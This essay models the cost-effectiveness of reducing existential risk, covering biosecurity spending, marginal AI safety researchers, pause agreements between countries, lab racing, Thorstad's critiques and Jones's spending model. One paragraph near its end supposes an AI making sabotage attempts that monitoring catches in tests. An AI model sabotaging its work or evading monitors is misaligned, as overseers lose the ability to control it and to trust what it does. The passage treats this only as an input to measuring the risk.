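Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, consider the cost of bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards. They estimate that a century of this would cost $250 billion. Their formula is

$$\text{cost per life-year} = \frac{C}{N \times L \times R}$$

where C is the cost, N is the expected number of catastrophes in a century, L is the number of life-years lost in each, and R is the share of the risk that the spending removes. For extinction, L is 10^16 and R is 1 percent.

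Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate N in three ways. The first estimate comes from a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant gave a 0.05 percent chance that a natural pandemic would end humanity by 2100 and a 2 percent chance that an engineered one would. The second starts with the chance that an accident in a US laboratory that makes flu viruses more dangerous will cause a pandemic. They double that chance to include deliberate misuse, multiply it by four to cover the rest of the world, and assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be existential, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". For the third, they extend the statistical pattern of deaths in past attacks and wars to events that kill more than five billion people, and assume that a tenth of those would end in extinction.

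| Basis of the estimate | Chance of extinction in a century | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 |
| Laboratory research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 |
| Past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 |

The highest cost is more than 12,000 times the lowest, and the chance of extinction is the only input that changes.

R may be the least certain input, although the table doesn't show this. The World Bank estimated that better health systems would prevent at least 20 percent of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie chose 1 percent for extinction because an attacker who wanted to kill everyone would probably design a disease to defeat medical treatment. They conclude that reducing extinction risk is at least 100 times as cost-effective as ordinary biosecurity, which costs $250,000 per life-year at best. If R were 0.01 percent instead,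 the most pessimistic estimate for extinction would be about $160,000 per life-year, and the advantage would almost disappear.

They also repeat the calculation for a government that discounts future benefits by 5 percent a year and so largely ignores distant generations. With the survey's figures, saving a life-year then costs between $1,300 and $52,000, less than the $100,000 that rich countries commonly accept for health care. With the laboratory figures, it costs between $330,000 and $16 million, so such a government's decision depends on which estimate of the danger it accepts.

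### One more AI safety researcher

A similar calculation for AI safety usually starts with a guess about what a much larger field could achieve. Suppose that 100,000 people would lower the risk by 20 percentage points compared with having nobody, and that the reduction grows with the logarithm of the number of people. When n people already work in the field, one more lowers the risk by

$$\frac{0.20}{n \times \ln(100{,}000)}$$

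With 350 people in the field, roughly its size a few years ago, one more person would lower the risk by about 50 in a million, or 0.005 percentage points. By 2025 the organisations that specialise in AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff, some 600 in technical work and 500 in policy and related work. At that size, one more person would lower the risk by 16 in a million. The count leaves out many people at universities and companies. If the true number is 2,200, the reduction is 8 in a million.

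The estimate depends just as much on the assumed total reduction of 20 percentage points. If the total were 2 points, adding one person to a field of 1,100 would reduce the risk by 1.6 in a million. The curve is also implausible for a very small field, since it credits the first ten people with 4 of the 20 points. If all 20 points instead come as the field grows from 1,100 people to 100,000, the next person reduces the risk by 40 in a million.

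Estimates of marginal impact differ partly because they assume different effects for the whole field. In the cautious case of the forum post *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, the field has a 1 percent chance of lowering the risk by 1 percent. In the median case, it has a 50 percent chance of lowering the risk by 5 percent. The expected reduction is 250 times as large in the median case, before accounting for a single researcher's contribution.

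Some estimates divide the total reduction in risk by the number of people in the field. If 1,100 people have lowered the risk by 10 percentage points, each has lowered it by about 91 in a million on average. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* objects that 500 people would probably have much more than half the effect of 1,000. The average therefore overstates what the next person adds, as it does for asteroid surveys.

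Money for the field is growing quickly. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is more than doubling its donations this year. The adviser Longview Philanthropy reported having directed a total of $89 million to AI risk by the end of 2025 and $266 million by June. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, cites an estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year in potential giving to all causes, and asks how much of it AI safety could use well. If money grows faster than the number of people able to lead projects, a donor's next dollar does less good, while a capable new researcher may become more valuable.

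If employing one person for ten years costs $2.5 million, a billion dollars would pay for 400 people, who would lower the risk by about 0.54 points under the formula. In Millett and Snyder-Beattie's most favourable case, $250 billion lowers the risk by 0.02 points. Per dollar, AI safety looks almost 7,000 times as effective as biosecurity, but this ratio depends on two guesses, the 20 points and the 1 percent, so it is weak evidence about where the money would do more good.

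### The chance of changing a policy

Cotton-Barratt's method for research of unknown difficulty might also apply to political lobbying, as he suggests in *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (2014). It fits some campaigns, but a scientific result usually stays available once somebody has published it, whereas a government can repeal a law or leave a treaty. A policy also lowers the risk only through what other people do because of it. The effect of policy work therefore takes the same form as the earlier calculation for Plan A:

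$$\Delta R = \Delta q \times (r_0 - r_1)$$

where Δq is the change in the chance that governments adopt the policy and keep it, r₀ is the risk without the policy, and r₁ is the risk with it.

Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a lasting international agreement by 0.1 percentage points, and the agreement would cut the risk by 40 points. The campaign lowers the risk by 0.001 × 40, or 0.04 points. This is 400 in a million, the same reduction as from 25 extra researchers who each lower the risk by 16 in a million.

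A figure like 0.1 percentage points is easier to examine in parts. There might be a 10 percent chance that two governments come close to an agreement but lack a workable inspection plan, a 5 percent chance that the campaign supplies one in time, and a 20 percent chance that nobody else would have. Multiplying these gives 0.1 percent. People who know the negotiations can dispute each part separately.

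A positive average effect can hide a risk of harm. Suppose a campaign has a 60 percent chance of raising the probability of agreement by 0.5 percentage points and a 40 percent chance of lowering it by the same amount, perhaps by making the subject partisan. Its expected effect is a gain of 0.1 points. Improving the campaign's judgement might then achieve more than doubling its budget would.

### How long an agreement can last

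*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models whether two rival countries would keep an agreement to pause AI development. In its example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped. This is because most of the lagging country's progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

Each country values a pause by both at 2.5, a race at 1.0, and a successful secret advance at 3.2. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries are back in the race. A country therefore has no reason to cheat if the chance p of timely discovery satisfies

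$$1.0 \times p + 3.2 \times (1-p) \le 2.5$$

which requires p to be at least 32 percent.

Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats later could catch up faster. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors then have less time to discover the cheating, so they must monitor more intensively, which costs more. But neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. With Gan's assumed costs, the countries can no longer afford enough monitoring after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months.

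Cooperation can last 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, but neither country has reason to join if it costs twice as much. A verified commitment to do the same safety research extends the original limit to 25.5 months. Research on cheap inspections could therefore make governments more likely to keep an agreement, even if it doesn't make the AI systems any safer. Gan warns that the values assigned to national survival and control are not based on evidence, so the months are only illustrative.

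The value of an agreement also depends on what would happen without it. In the same paper's simulation, the risk is 80 percent if both countries race, 29 percent if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27 percent if both do. An agreement to pause together therefore lowers the risk by 53 percentage points if the alternative is a race, but by only 2 if the leader would have paused anyway. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes developing the most advanced AI in the model. With a joint pause of 24 months, the risk is 7 percent under that assumption, but 79 percent if the danger lasts until the other country finishes too.

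### Passing a law and lowering a risk

New York's RAISE Act requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A group that campaigned for it could count its passage as a success, but passage alone doesn't reduce the risk. The risk falls if a company then acts more safely than it otherwise would have, such as by delaying a model after an incident report reveals a fault. A company that already published its plans, or had to do so under California's similar law, may change very little. The law could still help later by giving officials the information they need for a stricter rule. An estimate should include the chance of that separately, because combining it with the direct effect without saying so makes the law look more effective than it is.

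*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) makes a similar distinction about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed this voluntary agreement in September 2026. Each promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

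In Gan's model, audits could lower the risk by leading labs to do more safety research. If every lab raised safety's share of its computing power from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. If the labs also followed a common rule on the pace of research, it would fall to 4.1 percent. The model doesn't measure how well the audits would work, so a good auditor might achieve more, for instance by stopping a dangerous release.

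### When safer AI means faster AI

Safety work can also speed up the development it is meant to make safe. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made language models easier to control but also made them much better products. A small acceleration can outweigh a lot of safety research. If an extra year before the deadline lowers the risk by six percentage points, as in the earlier example of growing alignment work, then bringing the deadline forward by one day raises it by about 160 in a million. That would cancel the work of ten researchers who each lower it by 16 in a million.

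Competition can produce the same effect even if the research doesn't speed anything up. In Gan's model of competing labs, three companies race for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys all three. Under a common rule, the labs would accept another month of delay if it lowered the summed hazard by 0.0025, enough to make up for receiving their profits a month later. Racing labs require a reduction of about 0.083. Each counts only a third of the danger it creates, which triples the requirement to 0.0075, and the fear of losing the prize adds another 0.075. Racing produces the full-speed scenario described earlier. The rule that is best for the labs would lengthen development from 18 to 69 months and lower the risk from 75 to 6 percent.

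If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept their old speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But delay would be less valuable to the labs, so they would raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, and the risk would fall only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain. If the same share applied to a single researcher's impact, a risk reduction of 16 in a million would shrink to about 11 or 12 in a million.

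One lab slowing down alone also reduces the risk less than a rule that binds all three. If a single lab slows to the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals slow too, from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the rule would achieve. If the prize were less valuable compared with what each lab keeps without winning, rivals could instead speed up in response to a small slowdown.

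Gan sets the strength of competition between labs so that they choose the speed in the AI Futures Project's scenario. Gan did not measure that strength, and the offset depends partly on it. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, racing adds much less risk, since the common rule lowers the risk by 21 points instead of 69.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), using a different model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. In their model, the more of its resources a firm puts into speed, the better its chance of finishing first, but the less it has left for safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

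Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether AGI is then more or less dangerous when it arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical level. A policy that changes the supply of chips could therefore help in one market and do harm in another. They also find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each help under some conditions.

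National rules have a similar weakness if a foreign rival keeps racing. In Gan's two-country simulation, a monthly ceiling on risk lowers the chance that the leading country's own AI causes a catastrophe but raises the chance of one worldwide. The ceiling slows the leader mainly near the end, when the follower can catch up by building very capable but less safe systems. The rule would therefore look successful in an estimate that covered only the regulated country.

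### Can the response itself be dangerous?

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp argue that studying existential risk could increase harm. Both worked at research institutes in Oxford and Cambridge that helped to found the field. They accept that studying global catastrophes is vital, but criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines the hope that technology will create better kinds of beings, the view that the best future contains the most total well-being, and a duty to put the far future first.

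If almost all value lies in the future, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk can seem to justify enormous sacrifices today. Cremer and Kemp fear that governments could use this reasoning to defend exceptional and dangerous actions, or treat a risk as a security emergency in which normal limits on power no longer apply. They also object that a small group with unusual moral views, backed by a few very rich donors, has greatly influenced which risks receive attention. They recommend separating the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction, and giving the public more say in what to do.

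One reply is that much of the work can be justified without an unusual view of the future. Newberry's figure of $31,600 per life counts only deaths around the time of an asteroid impact, and preparing for pandemics also helps ordinary health systems. This reply is convincing for telescopes and clinics, but less so for measures whose case depends on trillions of future lives, such as Matheny's asteroid defence at $125,000 per present life-year.

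A defender of the field can also include possible harm in the calculation. A system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also be used to push one towards it. The natural chance of an impact by a very large asteroid is about 1 in 1.5 million per century, so a deflection system that created a 1 in a million chance of somebody causing such an impact would add more danger than it could remove. Including this harm gives a more honest answer, but the chance of misuse is even harder to estimate than the chance of an impact. The people who estimate it may also want to build the system, which is a good reason to involve others.

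Public deliberation also carries a risk, because a danger may grow while people discuss it. Cremer and Kemp's argument is most persuasive for measures that would concentrate power or be hard to reverse, because a mistake could last. It gives little reason to delay a measure that is easy to reverse, such as a disease survey that a government can cancel next year.

### Credit for a disaster that never happened

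The smallpox programme could count cases before and after its work, but the absence of an existential catastrophe is weak evidence that a particular project helped. Suppose a programme either cut the risk of catastrophe over a decade from 10 to 5 percent or had no effect, and people think the two equally likely. Surviving the decade should raise their confidence that it worked from 50 to only 51.4 percent, because survival was likely in either case.

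Credit is harder to assign when several groups work together. If three groups were all essential to a treaty, each can truthfully say that there would have been no treaty without it, and a funder who added up their claims would count the same reduction in risk three times. If any one of them could have secured the treaty alone, none made a difference by this test, since the treaty would have happened without it. Comparing the outcomes with and without a group still helps in deciding whether it should join an effort, but it isn't a way to divide the credit afterwards.

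Estimates of impact are so uncertain that a funder should adjust an unusually high one towards what similar projects typically achieve. For example, similar projects might typically lower the risk by 1 in a million, while a new project is estimated to lower it by 100 in a million. If both figures could easily be wrong by the same factor, a reasonable compromise is 10 in a million, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

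Intermediate results can reduce the uncertainty if they are clearly connected to the danger and could turn out badly. Researchers can check whether other teams reproduce a safety method and whether a company changes a model because of it. Before and after a policy campaign, observers can record how likely they think the policy is to be adopted. If it becomes law, they can compare the companies it covers with similar ones it doesn't. Inspectors can time how long they take to find a staged violation.

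Even a good measure has to be converted into a change in risk. Suppose better monitoring raises the share of an AI's sabotage attempts that people catch in tests from 50 to 90 percent. The share they miss then falls from 50 to 10 percent, a drop of four fifths. If sabotage accounts for a tenth of the summed hazard, that sum falls by 8 percent, provided that real attempts are as easy to catch as staged ones.

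## Does reducing the risk this century secure the future?

Matheny counted the 1.6 million years that humanity might otherwise last as a benefit of asteroid defence, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie made a similar assumption for biosecurity. But humanity could survive one catastrophe this century and die out in another the next, in which case most of those years would be lost.

Suppose the existential risk is 20 percent in every century. The chance of surviving ten centuries is 0.8^10, about 11 percent. Halving the risk in the first century alone raises that chance only to 0.9 × 0.8^9, about 12 percent. Halving the risk in all ten centuries raises the chance to 0.9^10, about 35 percent. Greenblatt expects a 7 percent risk to remain under his Plan A. If even that risk recurred every century, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be only about 48 percent.

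### What one safer century is worth

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, calculates the value of such an effort with a simple model that he takes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r, and extinction ends all value. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

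$$V = v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

At a risk of 20 percent, the future is worth only 4v. At 0.1 percent it is worth 999v.

Now suppose people remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave later risks unchanged. They prevent a catastrophe with probability f × r. If they do prevent one, they save this century and the expected future after it, which together are worth v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The value of their work is therefore

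$$f \times r \times \frac{v}{r} = f \times v$$

The value of halving this century's risk does not depend on r, the size of that risk. If the risk is 20 percent, halving it has a 10 percent chance of saving a future that lasts five centuries on average, counting this one, so it is worth half a century. If the risk is 2 percent, halving it has a 1 percent chance of saving a future that lasts fifty centuries on average, which is also worth half a century.

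Removing all of this century's risk is worth v. With ten billion people alive, v is a trillion life-years, which is still a great deal, but it is a ten-thousandth of the 10^16 life-years that Millett and Snyder-Beattie take to be at stake.

### Changes that do not restore a huge value

Many people who work on existential risk believe both that the risk is very high and that reducing it is overwhelmingly valuable. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the argument, Thorstad tests whether four changes to the model can reconcile the two beliefs, and three of the changes are not enough.

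He first suggests that cutting the risk from 20 to 10 percent may be much harder than cutting it from 2 to 1, so it might be fairer to compare equal cuts in percentage points. On that comparison, a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.005v when the risk is 20 percent and 0.5v when it is 0.2 percent. The same cut is worth a hundred times less at the higher risk because the future it protects is much shorter.

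Later centuries might also be better or more populous than this one. If value grows linearly, the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first. With quadratic growth it is worth a hundred times as much, and with cubic growth a thousand times. Cubic growth might happen if people settled space in every direction at a steady speed. The table gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk.

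| Growth in value | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

If each century is worth more than the last, every figure rises, but the figures rise least where the risk is high. Exponential growth is an exception. If each century were worth 25 percent more than the last, which is growth of about 0.22 percent a year, the growth would fully offset a 20 percent risk per century, and the total expected value would be infinite. Thorstad considers endless exponential growth implausible. At 2.1 percent a year, average income would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries, and happiness does not rise in proportion to income.

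Thorstad also lets people today reduce the risk in all future centuries. The value is then

$$\frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{v}{r}$$

If the risk is 20 percent, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth five ninths of v, and permanently halving it is worth 5v. Even a permanent 90 percent cut is worth only 45v. Few institutions founded today are likely to still be reducing risk in a million years.

### Three corrections to published estimates

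Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, looks for the same problem in well-known estimates. Bostrom calculated that if 10^16 people could live on Earth over the next billion years, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. The arithmetic is correct if "risk" means the cumulative risk over the billion years. But for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long at a constant risk, the risk per century would have to be below two in a million, about 100,000 times lower than 20 percent. This tiny reduction in cumulative risk would therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk per century, across centuries that nobody alive can control.

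Estimates also tend to leave out background risk, the other dangers that remain after people reduce one. Somebody who survives a pandemic may still die in a nuclear war. The table below applies Thorstad's correction to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's cost per life-year, assuming a total risk of 20 percent per century.

| Basis of the estimate | Original cost | With background risk | If the work lowers only this century's risk |
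|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | $0.125 to $5 | $50 to $2,000 | $250 to $10,000 |
| Laboratory research | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $62,500 to $3.1 million |
| Past attacks and wars | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $36,000 to $100,000 |

Thorstad's own upper figures for the survey are a tenth of these, because he starts its range at a risk of 0.5 percent instead of 0.05 percent. Either way, every figure in the last column is above the roughly $100 per life-year he gives for the best global health charities.

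Thorstad's other correction is to estimates of future population, many of which multiply the number of people a planet or galaxy could support by the time it stays habitable. Demographers instead consider how many children people will have. Women worldwide had about 2.3 children each in 2022, and in most rich countries the figure has been below two for decades. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the rate settles at 1.66. At that rate, at most 20 to 30 billion more people would be born, even without a catastrophe, compared with the 50 million billion in one popular estimate.

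Groups with large families might eventually reverse the decline, but Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling in those groups too, and that children often don't have as many children as their parents did. Still, the projection assumes that the birth rate will stay the same for many centuries, when it has more than halved since 1965. Even if the projection is right, there is a strong reason to prevent extinction, since 30 billion future people are almost four times as many as are alive today.

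The corrections for period risk and background risk assume that the danger never passes. If it ended with this century, a project that prevented a pandemic would save nearly the whole future, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie's original cost estimates would be about right. Fewer births would still mean fewer people in that future.

### A short period of danger

Carl Sagan's "time of perils", the fourth change that Thorstad considers, is such a case, with high risk now and very low risk afterwards. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then falls permanently to s. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

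$$f v\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + f r(1-r)^{N-1} \times \frac{v(1-s)}{s}$$

The term before the plus sign covers the dangerous centuries and can't exceed v. The term after it is the increase in the chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future, and it can be huge. The next table again shows the effect of removing a tenth of this century's risk, which starts at 20 percent.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
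|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 27v | 0.1v |

Reducing existential risk this century has large value only if the period of danger is short and the risk afterwards is very low. *High risk, low reward* compares two people who each face a 20 percent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do almost anything to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

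Ord calls the safe state at the end of such a period existential security. According to *What is existential security*, the yearly risk doesn't have to reach zero, but it must either keep falling or be extremely low and steady. Even a risk of 0.01 percent per century adds up to a 63 percent chance of catastrophe over a million years. Ord wants humanity to reach security first, then take time for what he calls the Long Reflection, and only then try to achieve its full potential.

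Each generation would have to keep the protections in place for people it will never meet, and no generation can punish a later one that stops doing so. Thorstad points out that if one generation runs a 10 percent risk, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million.

### Reasons to expect safety later

The best reason to think that reducing the risk this century could secure the future is that some dangers occur only once. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that superintelligence is mainly a danger of this kind, which it calls a step risk, and so shouldn't be modelled as a constant rate of risk. Superintelligence may prove impossible to build, or people may survive its arrival, and a well-behaved superintelligence might then prevent other catastrophes. The essay puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival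 at 5 or 10 percent. When a reader asked why not 0.5 or 50 percent, the author called the estimate a subjective judgement.

The past offers some support, since humans have existed for about 3,000 centuries, which would have been practically impossible at 20 percent risk in each. A commenter under the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argues that today's high risk is therefore the surprising part, and that a return to low risk is not much stranger than a permanent rise. Another replies that the new danger comes from technology, so it could keep rising or fluctuate as technology changes. A quick fall to a very low level is only one of many possibilities.

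People usually believe that existential risk is high because technology has become so powerful. Thorstad thinks this implies that later technology should be even more dangerous, unless people become much better at managing it. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little explanation of how greater wisdom would reduce the risk by a factor of thousands. For example, if a country with 5 percent of the world's people came to care equally about foreigners, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. The growth model in which rising wealth eventually pays for safety gives a more definite mechanism, but it relies on governments choosing well.

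Space settlement is another proposed way to secure the future, since an asteroid that hit one planet would spare the others. But Ord puts all natural existential risk this century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all existential risk. People who could kill everyone on Earth with an engineered disease could probably also send it to Mars. Settlements many light years away would be harder to reach, but founding them would take millennia.

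The risk doesn't have to fall suddenly. A commenter on *Rule high stakes in, not out*, a blog post by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, works out that the expected future is very large even if the risk only falls in inverse proportion to the number of the century. Suppose the risk is 20 percent in the first century, 10 percent in the second, 2 percent in the tenth and 0.2 percent in the hundredth. Humanity then has a 54 percent chance of lasting ten centuries and about a 3 percent chance of lasting a billion years, and removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth more than 10,000v.

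Part of such a fall might reflect what people learn about the risk, because a species that has survived for a million years probably faces a low one. The Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change, used a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction, which gives less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites Yew-Kwang Ng's view that the rate should be at least ten times lower. Someone who thinks 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent equally likely should expect about an 18 percent chance of surviving that long. In Thorstad's simple model, this uncertainty doesn't make halving this century's risk more valuable, because halving it is worth 0.5v at either rate. Halving it would be worth more only if there were some chance that the risk is high now and low later.

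### How likely does the safe future have to be?

Chappell argues that reducing this century's risk can have a large expected value even if lasting safety is unlikely. If this century and the next each carry a 20 percent risk, and every later century carries a risk of one in a million, then removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 16,000v. Someone who gives that scenario a 1 percent chance, and otherwise expects the danger to last forever, should still value the reduction at about 160v.

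In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), Thorstad replies that even a 1 percent probability needs evidence. In the scenario, the risk is very high now, soon falls by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and stays low for a million years or more. Anyone can invent futures with enormous stakes, such as one in which a dictator tortures everybody for ages, and most of them must have tiny probabilities because they can't all come true. He also objects to repeating the argument. If a supporter relies on small chances that safety will last, that the population will be huge and that their ethical theory is correct, the product of those chances may be very small.

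In the comments, Chappell answers that a period of danger followed by safety is far more credible than such inventions. He adds that the paper he was criticising called the arguments for this hypothesis inconclusive but didn't show that its probability was negligible. He is right about the logic of expected value, but we still need a basis for estimating the probability.

*Charting the precipice* (Bernard 2023), written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, lists 18 premises that may be needed to argue that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable because aligned AI will end the danger. Some premises are that the AI can deal with the other existential risks, stays aligned indefinitely and never comes under the control of people who would misuse it. Another is that no unknown danger destroys humanity first. Other premises concern value, such as whether future people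 and animals will have good lives and whether their welfare counts as much as that of people today.

If each of the 18 premises independently had a 75 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true would be 0.56 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be 0.00038 percent. Bernard warns against taking these figures literally, since some premises may be unnecessary and many are related. For instance, an AI that can prevent pandemics is more likely to be able to stop a dangerous rival. He concludes that a low probability is reasonable, and that anyone who relies on this version alone must be willing to act on a chance below 1 percent.

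Even so, the exact probability matters. With the 16,000v from the earlier example, a probability of 0.56 percent makes the reduction worth about 90v, while 0.00038 percent adds only about 0.06v to the 0.1v it is worth even if the danger never ends. A larger future population would raise both values. Thorstad grants that on many assumptions, even a one in a million chance of a strong version would be enough to make the reduction astronomically valuable.

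### Is survival enough for a good future?

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi ask whether avoiding existential catastrophe should be the only goal even for people who care most about the distant future. Bostrom had proposed roughly that as a rule of thumb. They divide the value of an action x, compared with doing nothing useful (b), into two parts:

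$$\Delta EV = (P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

where P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The part before the plus sign comes from making survival more likely, and the rest from making the surviving world better or worse.

In their example, governments could form a strong world government to stop terrorists with biological weapons. This would lower the risk of extinction from 1 percent to zero, but it would also make the future 5 percent less valuable for as long as it lasted, because there would be less diversity and more authoritarian control. If the future is otherwise worth 100, preventing extinction adds 1 and these harms subtract 5, yet Bostrom's rule still favours forming the world government.

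The rule would work if nearly every future were either almost worthless or almost as good as possible. One reason to expect this is that any decent society might gradually discover what is right and act on it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that a secure dictator could learn what is right and not care, or could refuse to hear the arguments.

Another reason is that value may have a ceiling. A peaceful world of a hundred billion free and happy people already seems close to ideal. But suffering doesn't seem to have such a limit, so futures could still differ enormously in how bad they are. The best use of resources may also be thousands of times better than almost any other, in which case only a future devoted to it would have much value by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this. Even if it is true, one group might use its share of space in the best way while others did not, and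 the total value would depend on how much space each group controlled.

Improvements to society must also last to matter as much as survival. MacAskill and Assadi think such improvements could last, because AI systems might enforce a constitution indefinitely, checking themselves against stored copies to keep their goals from changing. Groups that settled different stars might also be able to defend them against almost any attacker. MacAskill and Assadi think some such arrangement is at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct.

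With a 20 percent existential risk and no later danger, halving the risk is worth as much as making the surviving future 12.5 percent better. If the risk is only 2 percent, halving it is worth as much as an improvement of about 1 percent. So as humanity becomes safer, improving the surviving future matters more relative to reducing the risk further. But researchers know even less about how to improve the distant future by 1 percent than about how to lower the risk of extinction, and people disagree about what would count as an improvement.

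MacAskill and Assadi suggest delaying some permanent decisions, for example with a temporary ban on claiming resources in space or treaties that expire unless governments renew them. An expiry date lets later generations correct a mistake, but it also lets them drop a protection they still need.

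## How much should be spent, and on what, if part of the risk cannot be removed?

A government can set a budget for existential risk without estimating how long humanity will last, if it counts only the benefit to people alive today. Jones (2025) takes this approach in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* He points out that during the COVID-19 pandemic Americans gave up almost 4 percent of GDP (gross domestic product, the value of a year's output) to limit a roughly 0.3 percent risk of death. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous.

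### A risk that money can only partly remove

In Jones's model, extinction either happens at the end of a set period, such as ten years, or not at all. Its probability is

$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\, e^{-\alpha N x}$$

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ (phi) is the share of it that spending can remove, N is the number of people, x is what each of them spends, and α sets how quickly the money works. More spending shrinks the part with the exponential towards zero. The rest, (1 − φ)δ₀, is the residual risk, and it stays the same however much people spend.

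Jones's baseline is a starting risk of 1 percent, half of which can be removed. Spending one year's GDP removes half of the removable part, which lowers the total risk to 0.75 percent. A second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625 percent, and no amount of spending can bring it below 0.5 percent. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules. Using that value, Jones calculates that the US should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years.

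| Change from the baseline | Best spending per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% of GDP | 0.67% |
| Starting risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| People also care about one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

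The country should spend less than in the baseline if spending does little to reduce the risk, but also if it is so effective that a smaller sum is enough.

Jones also ran ten million simulations, varying the starting risk from 0 to 2 percent and the share of it that can be removed from none to all. Optimal spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP a year and is at least 1 percent in about two thirds of cases. In the other third, it is nearly always zero, because the risk is tiny, little of it can be removed, or spending does little to reduce it. Cutting any one of these three values to a fifth of its baseline is enough to bring optimal spending to zero.

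### Ten years of costs

Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year is hard to reconcile with Jones's own values. With GDP at about $85,000 per person, the programme would cost each American roughly $134,000 over ten years. It would lower their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life.

The model seems to measure spending as a share of a ten-year period but the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is. If both are measured in years, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best policy is to spend nothing. The average from the simulations is too high for the same reason.

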